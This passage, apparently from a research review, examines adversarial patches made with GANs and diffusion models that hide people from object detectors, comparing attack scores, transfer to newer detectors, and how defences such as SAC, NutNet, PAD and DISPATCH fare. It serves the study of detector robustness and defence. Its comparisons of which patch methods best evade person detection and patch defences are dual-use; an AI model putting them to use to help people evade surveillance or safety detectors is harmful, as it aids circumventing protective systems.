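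The multiplication in the example does not apply to every detector either. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain objects and then classifies each one. Recent YOLO versions have no objectness score, as *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) notes, so an attack on them has to change the class scores. It could lower all of them, leaving no label, or raise one. YOLOv3 scores each category separately, so a box can also lose "person" without gaining "dog".

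A person can also count as missed when the detector has found him. If the patch makes the detector draw a box around only his legs, the box may have the correct label, "person", and a high confidence score, but it overlaps too little with the reference box to count as a detection.

A detector can give a new label for reasons other than the patch. *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples* recorded every label YOLOv2 gave in its filmed scenes, and "bottle" appeared often even with no adversarial patch. A "dog" label on a man in a dog shirt is therefore evidence that the shirt had an effect only if the detector gives that label less often when he wears a plain shirt.

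## Whether detectors recognise the object on the patch

No published study appears to have measured how often a detector or classifier recognises the object that a GAN patch depicts, though one may exist among the many papers that cite Hu and colleagues. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of patch, software that detects patches in photographs, and scores that compare a patch with another picture.

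The groups that made GAN patches wanted to know whether a detector still found people and other real objects, so they did not count labels on the patch. They could have counted them with little extra work, because a detector outputs every labelled box it finds. For example, they could have used the runs that produced the mAP values for "person" to count "dog" boxes on the shirt.

### Claims without a count

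Miao, Li and colleagues (2024) come closest to claiming a result in *AdvLogo*, where they made dog patches with a diffusion model. They hypothesise that some pictures look like dogs to people but cause detectors to "misclassify or fail to recognize the object". The "object" could be the dog in the picture or the person wearing it, but their experiments cover only the person. They report how well seven detectors found people behind the patch, but not whether any detector labelled the patch "dog". The results support the claim that a doglike picture can hide a person, but don't show whether detectors fail to recognise the dog.

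*DAP* mentions, as a hypothetical example rather than a measured result, that an attack on the class probability could make a detector classify a person as a dog. It also shows detection results for patches that depict a cat and a bicycle. COCO has both categories, so a detector could have labelled these patches correctly, but the scores are again for the wearer, not the depicted object. These patches are also pixel-optimised, with a loss term that keeps them close to a chosen picture, so results for them would not show whether detectors recognise the objects on GAN patches.

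Lapid and colleagues argue that naturalistic patches align with the detector's data distribution, which helps them go unnoticed. If the alignment were close, a detector trained on photographs of dogs should find a dog in a dog patch. They did not test this, and they note that many of their patches came out highly abstract, which gives some reason to doubt it.

### Patches designed to receive a label

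Some patches are optimised to make a detector report an object that is not there, and researchers have recorded the labels detectors give them. In *DISPATCH*, Ma, Aldeen and colleagues (2025) ran three COCO-trained detectors on 873 photographs from APRICOT, each showing one printed patch of this kind. They counted an attack as successful if the detector drew at least one wrong box on the patch with a confidence above 0.3.

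In real photographs, the three detectors found some object on the patch in an average of 42.4% of cases, but they detected the category the attacker had optimised the patch for in only 8.2%. The rate for the target category was 17.1% for Faster R-CNN, 5.9% for RetinaNet and 1.7% for SSD.

The 8.2% rate for the APRICOT patches does not predict how often a detector would correctly name the object on a GAN patch. The rate for GAN patches might be even lower, because the search for a patch does not usually favour images that the detector labels "dog". But it could also be higher, because a GAN patch starts out as a picture of a dog, whereas the APRICOT patches look like noise.

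Image classifiers can be much easier than detectors to steer towards a chosen label. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), the classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When a printed sticker optimised for the label "toaster" was placed next to the banana, it labelled the photograph "toaster" with 99% confidence. A classifier gives the whole photograph one label, so the sticker only had to outweigh the banana. A detector would also have had to draw a box around the sticker.

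### Categories missing from the detector's list

A COCO-trained detector has only 80 labels, so it cannot correctly label a patch that shows anything else. ImageNet classifiers have more labels and could recognise some of the objects that the detector cannot. The table lists the pictures used by Hu et al. and Pavlitskaya et al.

| Depicted category | Correct COCO label | ImageNet category |
|---|---|---|
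| Dog | Dog | Many breeds |
| Bulbul or peacock | Bird | One for each species |
| Penguin | Bird | King penguin |
| Daisy | None | Daisy |
| Anime face | None | None |

A missing label on a daisy patch is therefore no evidence that the patch no longer looks like a daisy. A label such as "potted plant" or "vase" would be wrong, but the detector might still have responded to something flowerlike. For birds, the detector can at best give the broad label "bird", so it cannot distinguish a peacock patch that still looks like a peacock from one that now looks like a pigeon.

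A detector may also respond differently to a patch if the detector has a label for the object shown. Miao and colleagues compared patches showing dogs, which are a COCO category, with patches showing trees, which are not. On YOLOv2, the detector they had optimised the patches against, two dog patches gave an mAP of 37.60% and 34.54%, and two tree patches gave 31.21% and 40.50%, so neither kind was clearly stronger. On six other detectors, the dog patches reduced mAP more, to averages of 44.13% and 48.99%, compared with 54.00% and 52.49% for the tree patches.

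Perhaps the other detectors recognised the dog, and this interfered with the "person" score, but two patches of each kind are too few to tell. Changing one word of the text prompt, from "8k" to "portrait", moved the average for dogs by almost five points, which is more than the gap between the weaker dog patch and the stronger tree patch. Counting the "dog" labels would have tested directly whether the detectors recognised the dog, but Miao and colleagues leave the cause to future research.

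### What a fair test needs

A fair test of whether a detector recognises the dog on a BigGAN patch would, like a test with people, include an ordinary BigGAN image made from the same label and a real photograph of a dog. All three should have the same size and position. If the model cannot detect the dog in the photograph, its failure on the patch does not show that the patch is harder to recognise.

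The test also needs a plain grey patch to measure how often the detector reports "dog" when no dog is visible. Researchers have to record the position of each box as well as its label, because many labels in *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples* belonged to other objects in the scene rather than to the vase under attack.

Some of these controls already exist in studies of patches that hide people from detectors. *MVPatch* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested the unaltered picture from which a patch was made. Averaged over eight detectors, the mAP for "person" was 65.7% with this picture, 74.1% with flat grey and 75.1% with random noise. In a separate test, volunteers held printed pictures in front of their chests. The attack on YOLOv2 succeeded in 5.0% of photographs with an ordinary picture, and in 8.3% and 19.4% with two GAN patches made using Hu and colleagues' method.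 One of the GAN patches therefore did little better than the ordinary picture. A recognition test could consist largely of rerunning a detector on similar photographs and recording any labels it gives the patch.

A patch may be too small for a detector to recognise the object on it. Many of these experiments shrink each photograph to 416 pixels a side before detection. Ma and colleagues set the height of a patch to 0.2 of the diagonal of the person's box, so if a person in the shrunken photograph is 200 pixels tall and 80 wide, the patch is about 43 pixels high. BigGAN's 128-pixel picture shrinks to a third of its width, and at that size a detector might miss a dog even in a good photograph.

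The test should also show the patch both on a person and alone on a plain background. *We Can Always Catch You* (2021) describes how the basic YOLO design assigns each object to the one grid cell that contains its centre. That cell outputs a single set of class probabilities, and the highest one determines the label. If the centre of a patch on the chest falls in the same cell as the centre of the person, the cell cannot report both a person and a dog, however clear the dog is. From YOLOv2 on, each box has its own class probabilities, which eases the problem, but a dog on a shirt is still unusual input for a detector. If a detector labels the patch a dog on a plain background but not on a shirt, the patch has kept at least some of its doglike features.

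Researchers also have to decide when a "dog" box counts as a detection of the patch. The APRICOT rule, which Ma and colleagues adopted, requires only that the box and the patch share at least a tenth of the area they cover together. This is too loose for a patch on a person. In the example above, the patch covers about 1,850 pixels and the person's box covers 16,000, so their overlap is 0.12. A box labelled "dog" around the whole man would pass, although the detector might have mislabelled the man. The usual minimum of 0.5 would exclude it.

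The detector under attack is a poor test of whether the object on the patch can be recognised, because the search may have lowered the objectness of every box near the patch, including one that would otherwise be labelled "dog". The test should therefore include at least one detector that was not used in the search. The same applies to classifiers. Lapid and colleagues used a ResNet-50 to pull their patches towards a class, so that network cannot serve as an independent check on the result.

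Here are invented results for two different patches, given as the share of photographs in which each detector labels the picture "dog":

| Picture on the shirt | Detector under attack | Another detector |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog | 80% | 80% |
| Ordinary BigGAN dog | 70% | 70% |
| Patch A | 10% | 65% |
| Patch B | 10% | 15% |
| Plain grey | 1% | 1% |

Patch A has kept the features that the second detector uses to identify a dog, so the first detector's failure comes from the attack. Patch B is harder to interpret because neither detector finds a dog on it. The patch may no longer show a recognisable dog, or the attack may work on both detectors. A test on the attacked detector alone could not distinguish the two patches, because it would give the same result for both. Adding more detectors and asking people what they see would help. Researchers would also need to test many patches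 generated from different starting vectors.

### Finding a patch and naming its picture

Papers on patches often use "recognise" to mean noticing that a patch is an attack, rather than identifying the object on it. Pavlitskaya and colleagues call noise patches "easily recognizable by humans" in this sense, and *DAP* defines a stealthy patch as one that the observer does not recognise. A patch showing a perfect picture of a dog would be unrecognisable in this sense, because nobody would suspect it of being an attack.

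Much of the machine evidence concerns finding patches in an image. The defence Segment and Complete (SAC), which Liu, Levine and colleagues published in 2022, uses a network to mark the pixels that seem to belong to a patch. A second step completes the patch's outline, and the software removes the region before the detector runs. SAC can do this without recognising what the patch depicts.

In the *Diffusion to Confusion* results above, SAC helped YOLOv2 much more against the patch by Thys and colleagues than against the GAN patch. It did not help against the diffusion patch, where the mAP stayed at 11.62%. Even the largest gain only brought the mAP to 24.53%, whereas YOLOv2 scored 72.66% with a plain grey patch in the tests by Hu and colleagues. If SAC had removed every patch cleanly, the mAP should have come much closer to that level.

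SAC learned from noise patches, so its gains depend on how closely a patch resembles them. It would probably produce little or no gain against a clear photograph of a dog, but the same might be true of a brown smear or a picture of a chair.

The appendix to *Diffusion to Confusion* describes further training of SAC on 10,000 COCO images, each with one of 1,000 diffusion patches pasted on it. This weakened the attack only slightly, so unfamiliar training data may not fully explain why SAC misses patches. Natural-looking patches may be hard to separate from the posters, prints and animals in ordinary photographs, even after training on examples. The appendix also includes pictures in which SAC finds and removes a GAN patch, so the defence does not always miss them.

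Ma and colleagues compared SAC with newer defences. For each detector, they remade the patches using the methods of Thys and colleagues and of Hu and colleagues, then measured the mAP for people on the INRIA photographs. Without a patch or a defence, YOLOv3 scored 91.0% and Faster R-CNN 96.3%. Higher values in the table mean a better defence.

| Defence | YOLOv3, noise patch | YOLOv3, GAN patch | Faster R-CNN, noise patch | Faster R-CNN, GAN patch |
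|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8 | 70.7 | 51.0 | 71.3 |
| SAC | 57.9 | 68.7 | 59.7 | 73.2 |
| Jedi | 75.0 | 76.0 | 84.2 | 77.7 |
| NutNet | 80.8 | 74.6 | 85.2 | 75.0 |
| PAD | 81.1 | 81.9 | 91.4 | 90.1 |
| DISPATCH | 90.3 | 84.0 | 93.2 | 90.6 |

SAC again did little against the GAN patch, and on YOLOv3 it made detection slightly worse, perhaps because it removed harmless parts of the photographs. The contrast between patches was clearest with NutNet, which on Faster R-CNN recovered about three quarters of the mAP lost to the noise patch but only 15% of the mAP lost to the GAN patch. NutNet uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, to reject blocks of the photograph that differ from normal image data. The GAN patch's blocks were presumably closer to normal image data than the noise patch's. A patch could pass this check if every block contained realistic fur,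 even if the animal had no head or legs.

PAD did far better against the GAN patch. It looks for regions that do not match their surroundings, and may well flag a picture of a dog on a person's chest for that reason. It might also flag a harmless printed dog, but Ma and colleagues did not include one. PAD's success therefore suggests that the GAN patch stood out from the person wearing it, but not that the picture was distorted.

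DISPATCH, Ma and colleagues' own method, redraws the whole photograph with a diffusion model and measures how much each pixel changes. It always sorts the pixels into two groups and replaces the group that changed more. It therefore replaces some pixels even when the photograph contains no patch, so replacing a region does not classify the picture there. Ma and colleagues note that patch-like patterns can remain visible after the replacement but no longer hide people from the detector. What a viewer sees in a patch can therefore be at least partly separate from what fools the detector.

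Some defences learn to report patches directly. *Adversarial YOLO* (2021) adds one category, "patch", to the categories of YOLOv2. This detector is correct when it labels a dog patch "patch", whereas a test of whether it recognises the depicted object would require the answer "dog". *You Cannot Easily Catch Me* (2021) trained a ResNet-18 network on 500 patched COCO images and the 500 clean originals, and the network learned to tell them apart with 90% accuracy. Its only possible answers were "adversarial" and "clean", so it could reach that accuracy without identifying what a patch depicts.

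NAPGuard (2024) is a detector designed specifically for naturalistic patches. It draws a box around each suspected patch and gives it a confidence score, so researchers can measure its average precision at finding patches. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), which presents a rival attack, tested NAPGuard on patches optimised against YOLOv2. NAPGuard's average precision was 99.46% on INRIA, the source of its training photographs, and between 42.92% and 58.15% on four other sets of photographs.

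NAPGuard often drew its boxes too small on those photographs or missed the patch, which the researchers attribute to the small size of the objects. The test is weak evidence about GAN patches, because the patches were made with another method and the researchers had an interest in showing that defences failed against it. It does show that a patch detector's score can depend strongly on the photographs around the patch. In the same tests, PAD sometimes mistook buildings behind pedestrians for patches.

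### Similarity to an original picture

Some papers compare a patch with a reference picture automatically. Zhou and colleagues used cosine similarity, which treats each picture's pixel values as a vector and measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. One of their patches had a similarity of 97.61% to their source picture, but a flat grey square, which shows no object, had 97.45%. A high value on this measure therefore does not show that a picture is recognisable.

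Zhou and colleagues therefore combined this measure with the distance between pixel values and rescaled the result so that grey scores 0 and the source picture scores 100. The same patch then scored 35.59. The new score is more informative, but it still depends on how well the two images match at each position. A copy of the picture with the dog moved to the left would score lower, although the dog would be just as easy to recognise. A GAN patch also has no fixed source picture, because its search begins from a random latent vector. Researchers could compare the patch with the generator's first output, but a patch that showed a different dog would then count as a failure.

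*Diffusion to Confusion* uses a measure that better reflects content. It compares a diffusion patch before and after the attack using CLIP, a network trained on pictures together with text. CLIP turns each picture into a list of numbers that reflects both its content and its style. If a patch starts as a clear dog and the numbers stay similar, it has probably kept some of its content. But the similarity score combines changes in content with changes in image quality, and there is no known value below which the dog can no longer be recognised. The comparison also leaves out GAN patches.

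CLIP could support a more direct test, because it can compare a picture with written labels such as "a dog", "a daisy" and "an anime face". This would avoid the gaps in COCO's list of categories. However, it would show how CLIP classifies the patch, and a detector in a surveillance system might respond to it quite differently.

### Labels from networks and from people

Even if several independent networks labelled a patch "dog", that would not show that people see a dog in it. In *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled* (2015), Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune presented images that people could not recognise but neural networks labelled with high confidence. A GAN patch could likewise keep the textures that lead a network to label it "dog" after people can no longer see a dog in it.

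Conversely, a person may immediately see a dog on a patch that a detector leaves unlabelled. Miao and colleagues describe such pictures in their hypothesis. A recognition test for machines therefore cannot replace one for people, and researchers should run both on the same patches and controls to find where the results differ.

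## Whether diffusion models solved the problem

GAN patches may look strange because the generator is too weak to make a good picture of a dog, or because the search damages a picture that was good to begin with. If the generator were the only cause, a better one would fix the patches without any change to the search. Diffusion models are better generators, and in several surveys people found diffusion patches more natural than GAN patches. But diffusion patches also deteriorate when the search can change them freely, and each of the diffusion methods below restrains the search in a way that Hu and colleagues did not. This suggests that the search causes much of the damage.

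### Adding noise and redrawing the dog

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. Its training examples are pictures mixed with random noise:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\; x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

Here $x_0$ is the clean picture, $\epsilon$ is the noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise level $t$ rises from 0 to 1,000. When $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.25, for example, the picture has a weight of 0.5 and the noise about 0.87. A network learns to estimate the noise in $x_t$, guided by a text prompt that describes the picture. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes it in steps. Stable Diffusion, the model used to make most of these patches, works on a compressed version of the picture and decodes it at the end.

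*Diffusion to Confusion* first generates an ordinary picture from a prompt such as "A high quality photo of a Pomeranian, clean background". A second prompt lists things to avoid, including weird eyes. In each round of the search, the program adds noise to the current patch up to level 500, halfway up the scale. It removes the noise in three steps under the same prompt, pastes the result on the people in the training photographs and runs the detector. It then works backwards through the detector and the noise removal to calculate how to change the patch from the start of the round.

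The loss is the same one Hu and colleagues used, so it still doesn't reward the patch for looking like a dog, but the redrawing keeps it looking like one. If the search adds a speck that disrupts the detector, the noise mostly hides it, and the network replaces it with something that fits a picture of a Pomeranian. The search can therefore lower the loss only through changes that survive the redrawing.

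### Removing the safeguards

The group varied the amount of noise to find out what it contributes. With noise below about 30% of the maximum, the images resembled those of Hu and colleagues, even though the generator was still Stable Diffusion. This observation is informal, but it suggests that a strong generator does not prevent such images when there is so little noise that the search changes the picture almost directly.

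At noise levels above about 70%, the gradient faded and the search made little progress. The pictures looked good but were shaped by neither the attack nor the original content. The group settled on levels between 40% and 60%. Its CLIP comparison of patches with their starting pictures used only four patches for each noise level.

In the other ablation, the group used the dog prompt only for the first picture and dropped it during the search, and the patch lost its natural look. YOLOv4-tiny's mAP was 8.21% with that patch and 8.45% with the patch that kept the prompt throughout. This 0.24-point difference is negligible, given that changing the starting vector alone moved Hu and colleagues' score by about ten points. Keeping the dog therefore barely weakened the attack, at least for this pair of patches, which is evidence against an inevitable trade-off between natural appearance and attack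 strength.

Dropping the prompt affects the generator as well as the search, because Stable Diffusion probably makes worse pictures without one. But the first picture was good and the later ones were not, so something during the search made them worse.

These patches differ from GAN patches in more than the type of generator, so comparing them doesn't isolate the generator's effect. Stable Diffusion has different training data from BigGAN, takes a sentence instead of a category label, and has far more numbers for the search to adjust than BigGAN's 120. The GAN method also has no step like the repeated noising and redrawing. The group repeated their attack on YOLOv4-tiny with other diffusion models, including one specialised in anime, but not with a GAN.

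Chen and colleagues came closer to simply swapping the GAN for a diffusion model. Like Hu and colleagues, they searched for the input of a frozen generator, but theirs was a diffusion model trained on about 5,000 cat photographs. They also changed the search by adding a loss term that penalises the starting noise when its mean and variance drift from those of a standard normal distribution. This term directly discourages extreme latent vectors, which a clipping limit of 50 hardly restricts.

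Chen and colleagues report that a detector labelled their patch a cat, and that detectors had not recognised GAN patches that looked like Pomeranians to people. If so, the diffusion patch kept features that a detector uses to identify a cat, while the GAN patches had lost the equivalent features for dogs. But they give no counts for either claim, and a generator trained only on cats is unlikely to produce much else.

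### Attack scores beside the GAN patches

The table compares patches tested on the detector they were made for. All figures are mAP in percent on the INRIA photographs, as each group reported them.

| Detector | Hu and colleagues (GAN) | *Diffusion to Confusion* | Chen and colleagues (diffusion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 12.06 | 11.62 | 11.73 |
| YOLOv3 | 34.93 | 28.53 | 31.96 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 10.02 | 8.31 | 13.36 or 13.76 |
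| YOLOv4 | 22.63 | 14.47 | 26.34 or 19.34 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 8.67 | 8.45 | 15.48 |
| Faster R-CNN | 42.47 | 37.81 | not tested |

The patches from *Diffusion to Confusion* scored lower than the GAN patches on all six detectors, though by less than half a point on YOLOv2 and YOLOv4-tiny. Chen and colleagues had mixed results. Two of their tables give different scores for YOLOv4, one above the GAN patch's score and one below it.

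Single diffusion patches did not transfer better overall than GAN patches. *Diffusion to Confusion* tested its diffusion patch for YOLOv4-tiny on nine detectors, where it averaged 38.35%. The GAN patch made for the same detector averaged 36.99%, which is slightly stronger, since a lower score means a better attack. The diffusion patch did better on five of the nine detectors but much worse on YOLOv4, with 68.89% against 46.80%. An ordinary generated picture with no attack in it scored 63.55% on YOLOv4, so the diffusion patch was no better at hiding people from that detector.

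A diffusion patch optimised jointly against all nine detectors averaged 32.35%. That beats the GAN patch, but the GAN patch was trained against only one of them. The noise-like patch by Thys and colleagues, made for YOLOv2 alone, averaged 19.86%.

Results on other photographs were also mixed. When the patches came from INRIA and the test photographs from MPII, the GAN patch was stronger (0.51%, against 2.38% for the diffusion patch). When the patches came from MPII and the photographs from INRIA, the diffusion patch was stronger (15.59%, against 22.05% for the GAN patch).

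### Limiting how far the picture can move

Later diffusion methods differ mainly in which part of the generation process they alter. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) lists several variants, including some that alter the frequencies of the starting noise and others that alter the encoding of an empty prompt. AdvLogo, by Miao and colleagues, does both.

The empty prompt matters because of how Stable Diffusion follows instructions. At each step, the network estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty one, and exaggerates the difference:

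$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{empty}} + \omega\,(\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \epsilon_{\text{empty}})$$

AdvLogo keeps the encoding of the prompt "a dog, 8k" fixed to preserve the dog in the image. Its search changes the starting noise and the encoding of the empty prompt in the first denoising step.

It changes the noise through a Fourier transform, which rewrites the noise as a sum of waves. Each wave runs through the whole latent vector, so altering one spreads a small change over every number. AdvLogo also limits the change to each wave's two components to 30. For a 512-pixel patch, Stable Diffusion's latent vector has 16,384 numbers, and the limit on the waves implies a root-mean-square change per number of at most

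$$\sqrt{\frac{30^2 + 30^2}{16{,}384}} \approx 0.33$$

The numbers in an ordinary latent vector have a standard deviation of 1, so the search can move the vector by only about a third of its typical length. The limit of 50 in Hu and colleagues' method allows a vector up to 50 times the typical length. The one-third figure applies only to the starting noise, because AdvLogo sets no such limit on the empty prompt's encoding.

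When Miao and colleagues searched the starting noise directly instead of its waves, the pictures became less recognisable. Both versions used the same generator and prompt, so this comparison also suggests that the search is one cause of the damage. But Miao and colleagues judged sample pictures themselves, and they do not say whether the direct search had an equally tight limit.

Changing the starting noise and changing the empty prompt both contributed to the attack. A patch made for YOLOv2 averaged 55.42% on six other detectors when the search changed only the noise, and 44.13% when it also changed the prompt. Changing only the prompt gave 71.70%, barely lower than the 73.92% of the unaltered picture.

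For each of the seven target detectors, AdvLogo's average on the other six was lower than the GAN method's, though only by half a point when the target was Faster R-CNN. But the GAN method did unusually badly in this test. Its patch for YOLOv4-tiny scored 57.58% on that detector, compared with the 8.67% that Hu and colleagues reported. AdvLogo also did badly in a later paper on a competing method. Miao and colleagues report 22.51% for it on YOLOv4-tiny, while Yan and colleagues list 78.17%, about the level of random noise. Differences in patch size and settings may explain some of these gaps, but a method's score in a competitor's paper is a poor guide to how well it can work.

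*BadPatch* (Wang, Ma and Jiang, 2024) starts from a reference image that the attacker chooses. It first finds the noise and the empty-prompt encodings from which Stable Diffusion reproduces that image almost exactly. The search then changes each number in the noise by at most 0.5. A mask keeps the background fixed, so the patch can have the outline of the object.

They found that the image tended to lose its meaning when they ran all 50 denoising steps, because small changes to the noise grew along the way. They therefore add noise only up to the halfway point and denoise in 25 steps. This keeps more of the original image in the starting noise, much as the middle noise levels do in *Diffusion to Confusion*.

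Even with these limits, the image degrades if the search continues. Wang and colleagues ran a second round starting from the finished patch, so the limit applied again to an image that had already changed. They used CLIP to compare the patches with a written description of the reference image. For the patch against Faster R-CNN, the similarity fell from 72.9% to 60.8%, while the attack success rate rose only from 37.3% to 38.5%. For YOLOv4-tiny, the similarity fell from 77.6% to 69.4% and the success rate rose from 75.5% to 79.1%. The generator did not change between rounds, so the extra searching must have lowered the similarity.

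### When the dog may become a bird

Diff-NAT, the method by Yan and colleagues, lets the image's category change during the search. It begins with the prompt "A high quality image of a dog". Stable Diffusion represents each word as a list of numbers, and the program adjusts the numbers for "dog" to lower the detector's score for "person". It alternates these updates with changes to the starting noise. The dog can gradually turn into another animal, such as a bird. The method allows this because a search confined to dogs may miss a clear picture of something else that hides people better.

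Yan and colleagues also clip the starting noise, with a limit of 0.2. As printed, their formula applies this limit to each latent number, which would change about 84% of the numbers in ordinary noise. They probably meant to limit how far each number moves from its starting value.

On YOLOv2, Diff-NAT's patch reduced average precision for "person" to 4.37%, compared with 9.70% for PG-ECAP, the best earlier naturalistic method in the Diff-NAT paper's comparison. The evidence is weaker on YOLOv4-tiny. The paper reports 9.64% for Diff-NAT, 23.70% for the GAN method and 23.15% for the method from *Diffusion to Confusion*, but the figures first published for those two methods were 8.67% and 8.45%, both lower than Diff-NAT's.

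An ablation on YOLOv3 tests whether changing the word helps. With patches 256 pixels a side, the full method scored 22.87%, changing only the word gave 32.97%, and changing only the starting noise, with "dog" fixed, gave 56.53%. At 512 pixels, the size at which Stable Diffusion works best, a patch with "dog" fixed scored 24.24%, almost as low as the full method at 256. Yan and colleagues do not give a 512-pixel result for the full method, so changing the word may help much less at that size.

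The choice of prompt mattered a lot at 512 pixels. With the prompt fixed, a cat on a windowsill gave 53.88%, a field of sunflowers 60.11%, and an astronaut riding a horse 25.35%. Some of this difference could be due to chance in the starting noise, but it supports the view that a category chosen by hand can be a poor choice for the attack.

Distortion is harder to judge when the category can change. In Hu and colleagues' method, the generator's label sets the category, so a patch labelled "dog" that looks like a bird has failed, but in Diff-NAT the same bird may be what the search was meant to find. The final word numbers can't be used to decide this either, because they need not match any word in the dictionary.

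The best available definition of what a patch shows is then what people see in it. If 90 of 100 viewers write "bird", the patch shows a recognisable bird, even though it began as a dog. If 30 write "bird", 30 write "dog" and 40 write something else, it doesn't clearly show anything (all numbers are invented). This test would measure viewers' agreement with each other rather than with the starting prompt. A detector test would need the viewers' answers first, because nobody could know the correct label without them.

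If an attacker only wants an unremarkable shirt, a clear picture of a bird works as well as a clear picture of a dog. But a report of the results could describe a damaged image as a successful change of category, for example when a dog has lost its ears and muzzle and the remaining shape looks vaguely like a bird.

### A chosen picture without a generator

*DAP* shows that a patch can resemble a chosen picture without any generator. Its pixels start out random, and the search changes them directly, as Thys and colleagues did. The difference is an extra loss term that rewards similarity to a target image, such as a photograph of a dog:

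$$L_{total} = L_{det} + 4 L_{sim} + 0.5 L_{tv}, \qquad L_{sim} = -\cos(P, N)^2$$

Here $P$ is the patch, $N$ is the target image and $\cos$ is the cosine similarity of their pixel values. Without the similarity term, the patch turned into conspicuous noise and YOLOv3-tiny's mAP was 2.54%. The method used no generator, so a weak generator could not have caused the noise. Adding the similarity term made the patch look like the target but weakened the attack, raising the mAP to 6.54%.

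Cosine similarity is a coarse measure of this, since a flat grey square can score about 97% against a photograph. Replacing a perfect copy with that square would raise the weighted loss by only about 0.2. The similarity term evidently worked well enough with the dog, but results varied with the target. On YOLOv3-tiny, mAP was 18.43% for a bicycle and 42.67% for a cat.

*DAP*'s 6.54% looks better than the 10.02% for Hu and colleagues' GAN patch, but it comes from a larger patch. At the size that *DAP* equates with Hu and colleagues' setting, its own patch scored 15.44%. The advantage of *DAP* lies in its resistance to creases and other distortions, which its makers included in the search. These raised the GAN patch's mAP on YOLOv3-tiny to 69.20%, while *DAP*'s rose only to 15.44%. (The two identical figures may mean that the size test also included creases.)

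The same group also tested how the clipping limit affects GAN patches on YOLOv3-tiny. Patches made with a limit of 1 looked more natural and gave an mAP of 23.43%, while those made with a limit of 100 looked unrealistic and gave 13.21%. The tighter limit therefore weakened the attack by about ten percentage points of mAP, twice as much as on YOLOv3. Both sets of patches came from the same generator, so a GAN can produce more natural patches when the search stays closer to its training range.

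### GAN patches on newer detectors

No study from 2026 appears to have retested GAN patches on current detectors, though one may exist. Yan and colleagues included them in their 2026 comparison, but none of its six detectors is newer than YOLOv4, from 2020. The most recent detectors in any of these tests are in Wang and colleagues' paper, which tested a GAN patch made for YOLOv4-tiny on YOLOv10s, YOLOv12s and two transformer-based detectors, DETR and RT-DETR. The table gives the attack success rate in percent, so higher values mean a stronger attack.

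| Detector | Plain grey | GAN patch made for YOLOv4-tiny | BadPatch made for YOLOv4-tiny | BadPatch made for this detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv4-tiny | 30.0 | 78.9 | 79.1 | 79.1 |
| YOLOv10s | 13.2 | 33.4 | 27.8 | 66.1 |
| YOLOv12s | 12.3 | 22.0 | 21.0 | 63.7 |
| DETR | 34.4 | 41.5 | 41.4 | 46.5 |
| RT-DETR | 16.5 | 48.3 | 46.5 | 56.3 |

The GAN patch and the diffusion patch were almost equally strong on YOLOv4-tiny, and the GAN patch transferred slightly better to all four other detectors. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the generator, because BadPatch's patches have irregular outlines, which Wang and colleagues found to be a disadvantage. Still, the results give no sign that diffusion made the attack stronger.

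The GAN patch was much less effective against YOLOv12s than against YOLOv4-tiny, but this does not show that newer detectors resist such attacks. A diffusion patch made specifically for YOLOv12s succeeded in 63.7% of cases. Wang and colleagues did not make a GAN patch for that detector, so it is unknown how effective one would be or whether it would still look like a dog.
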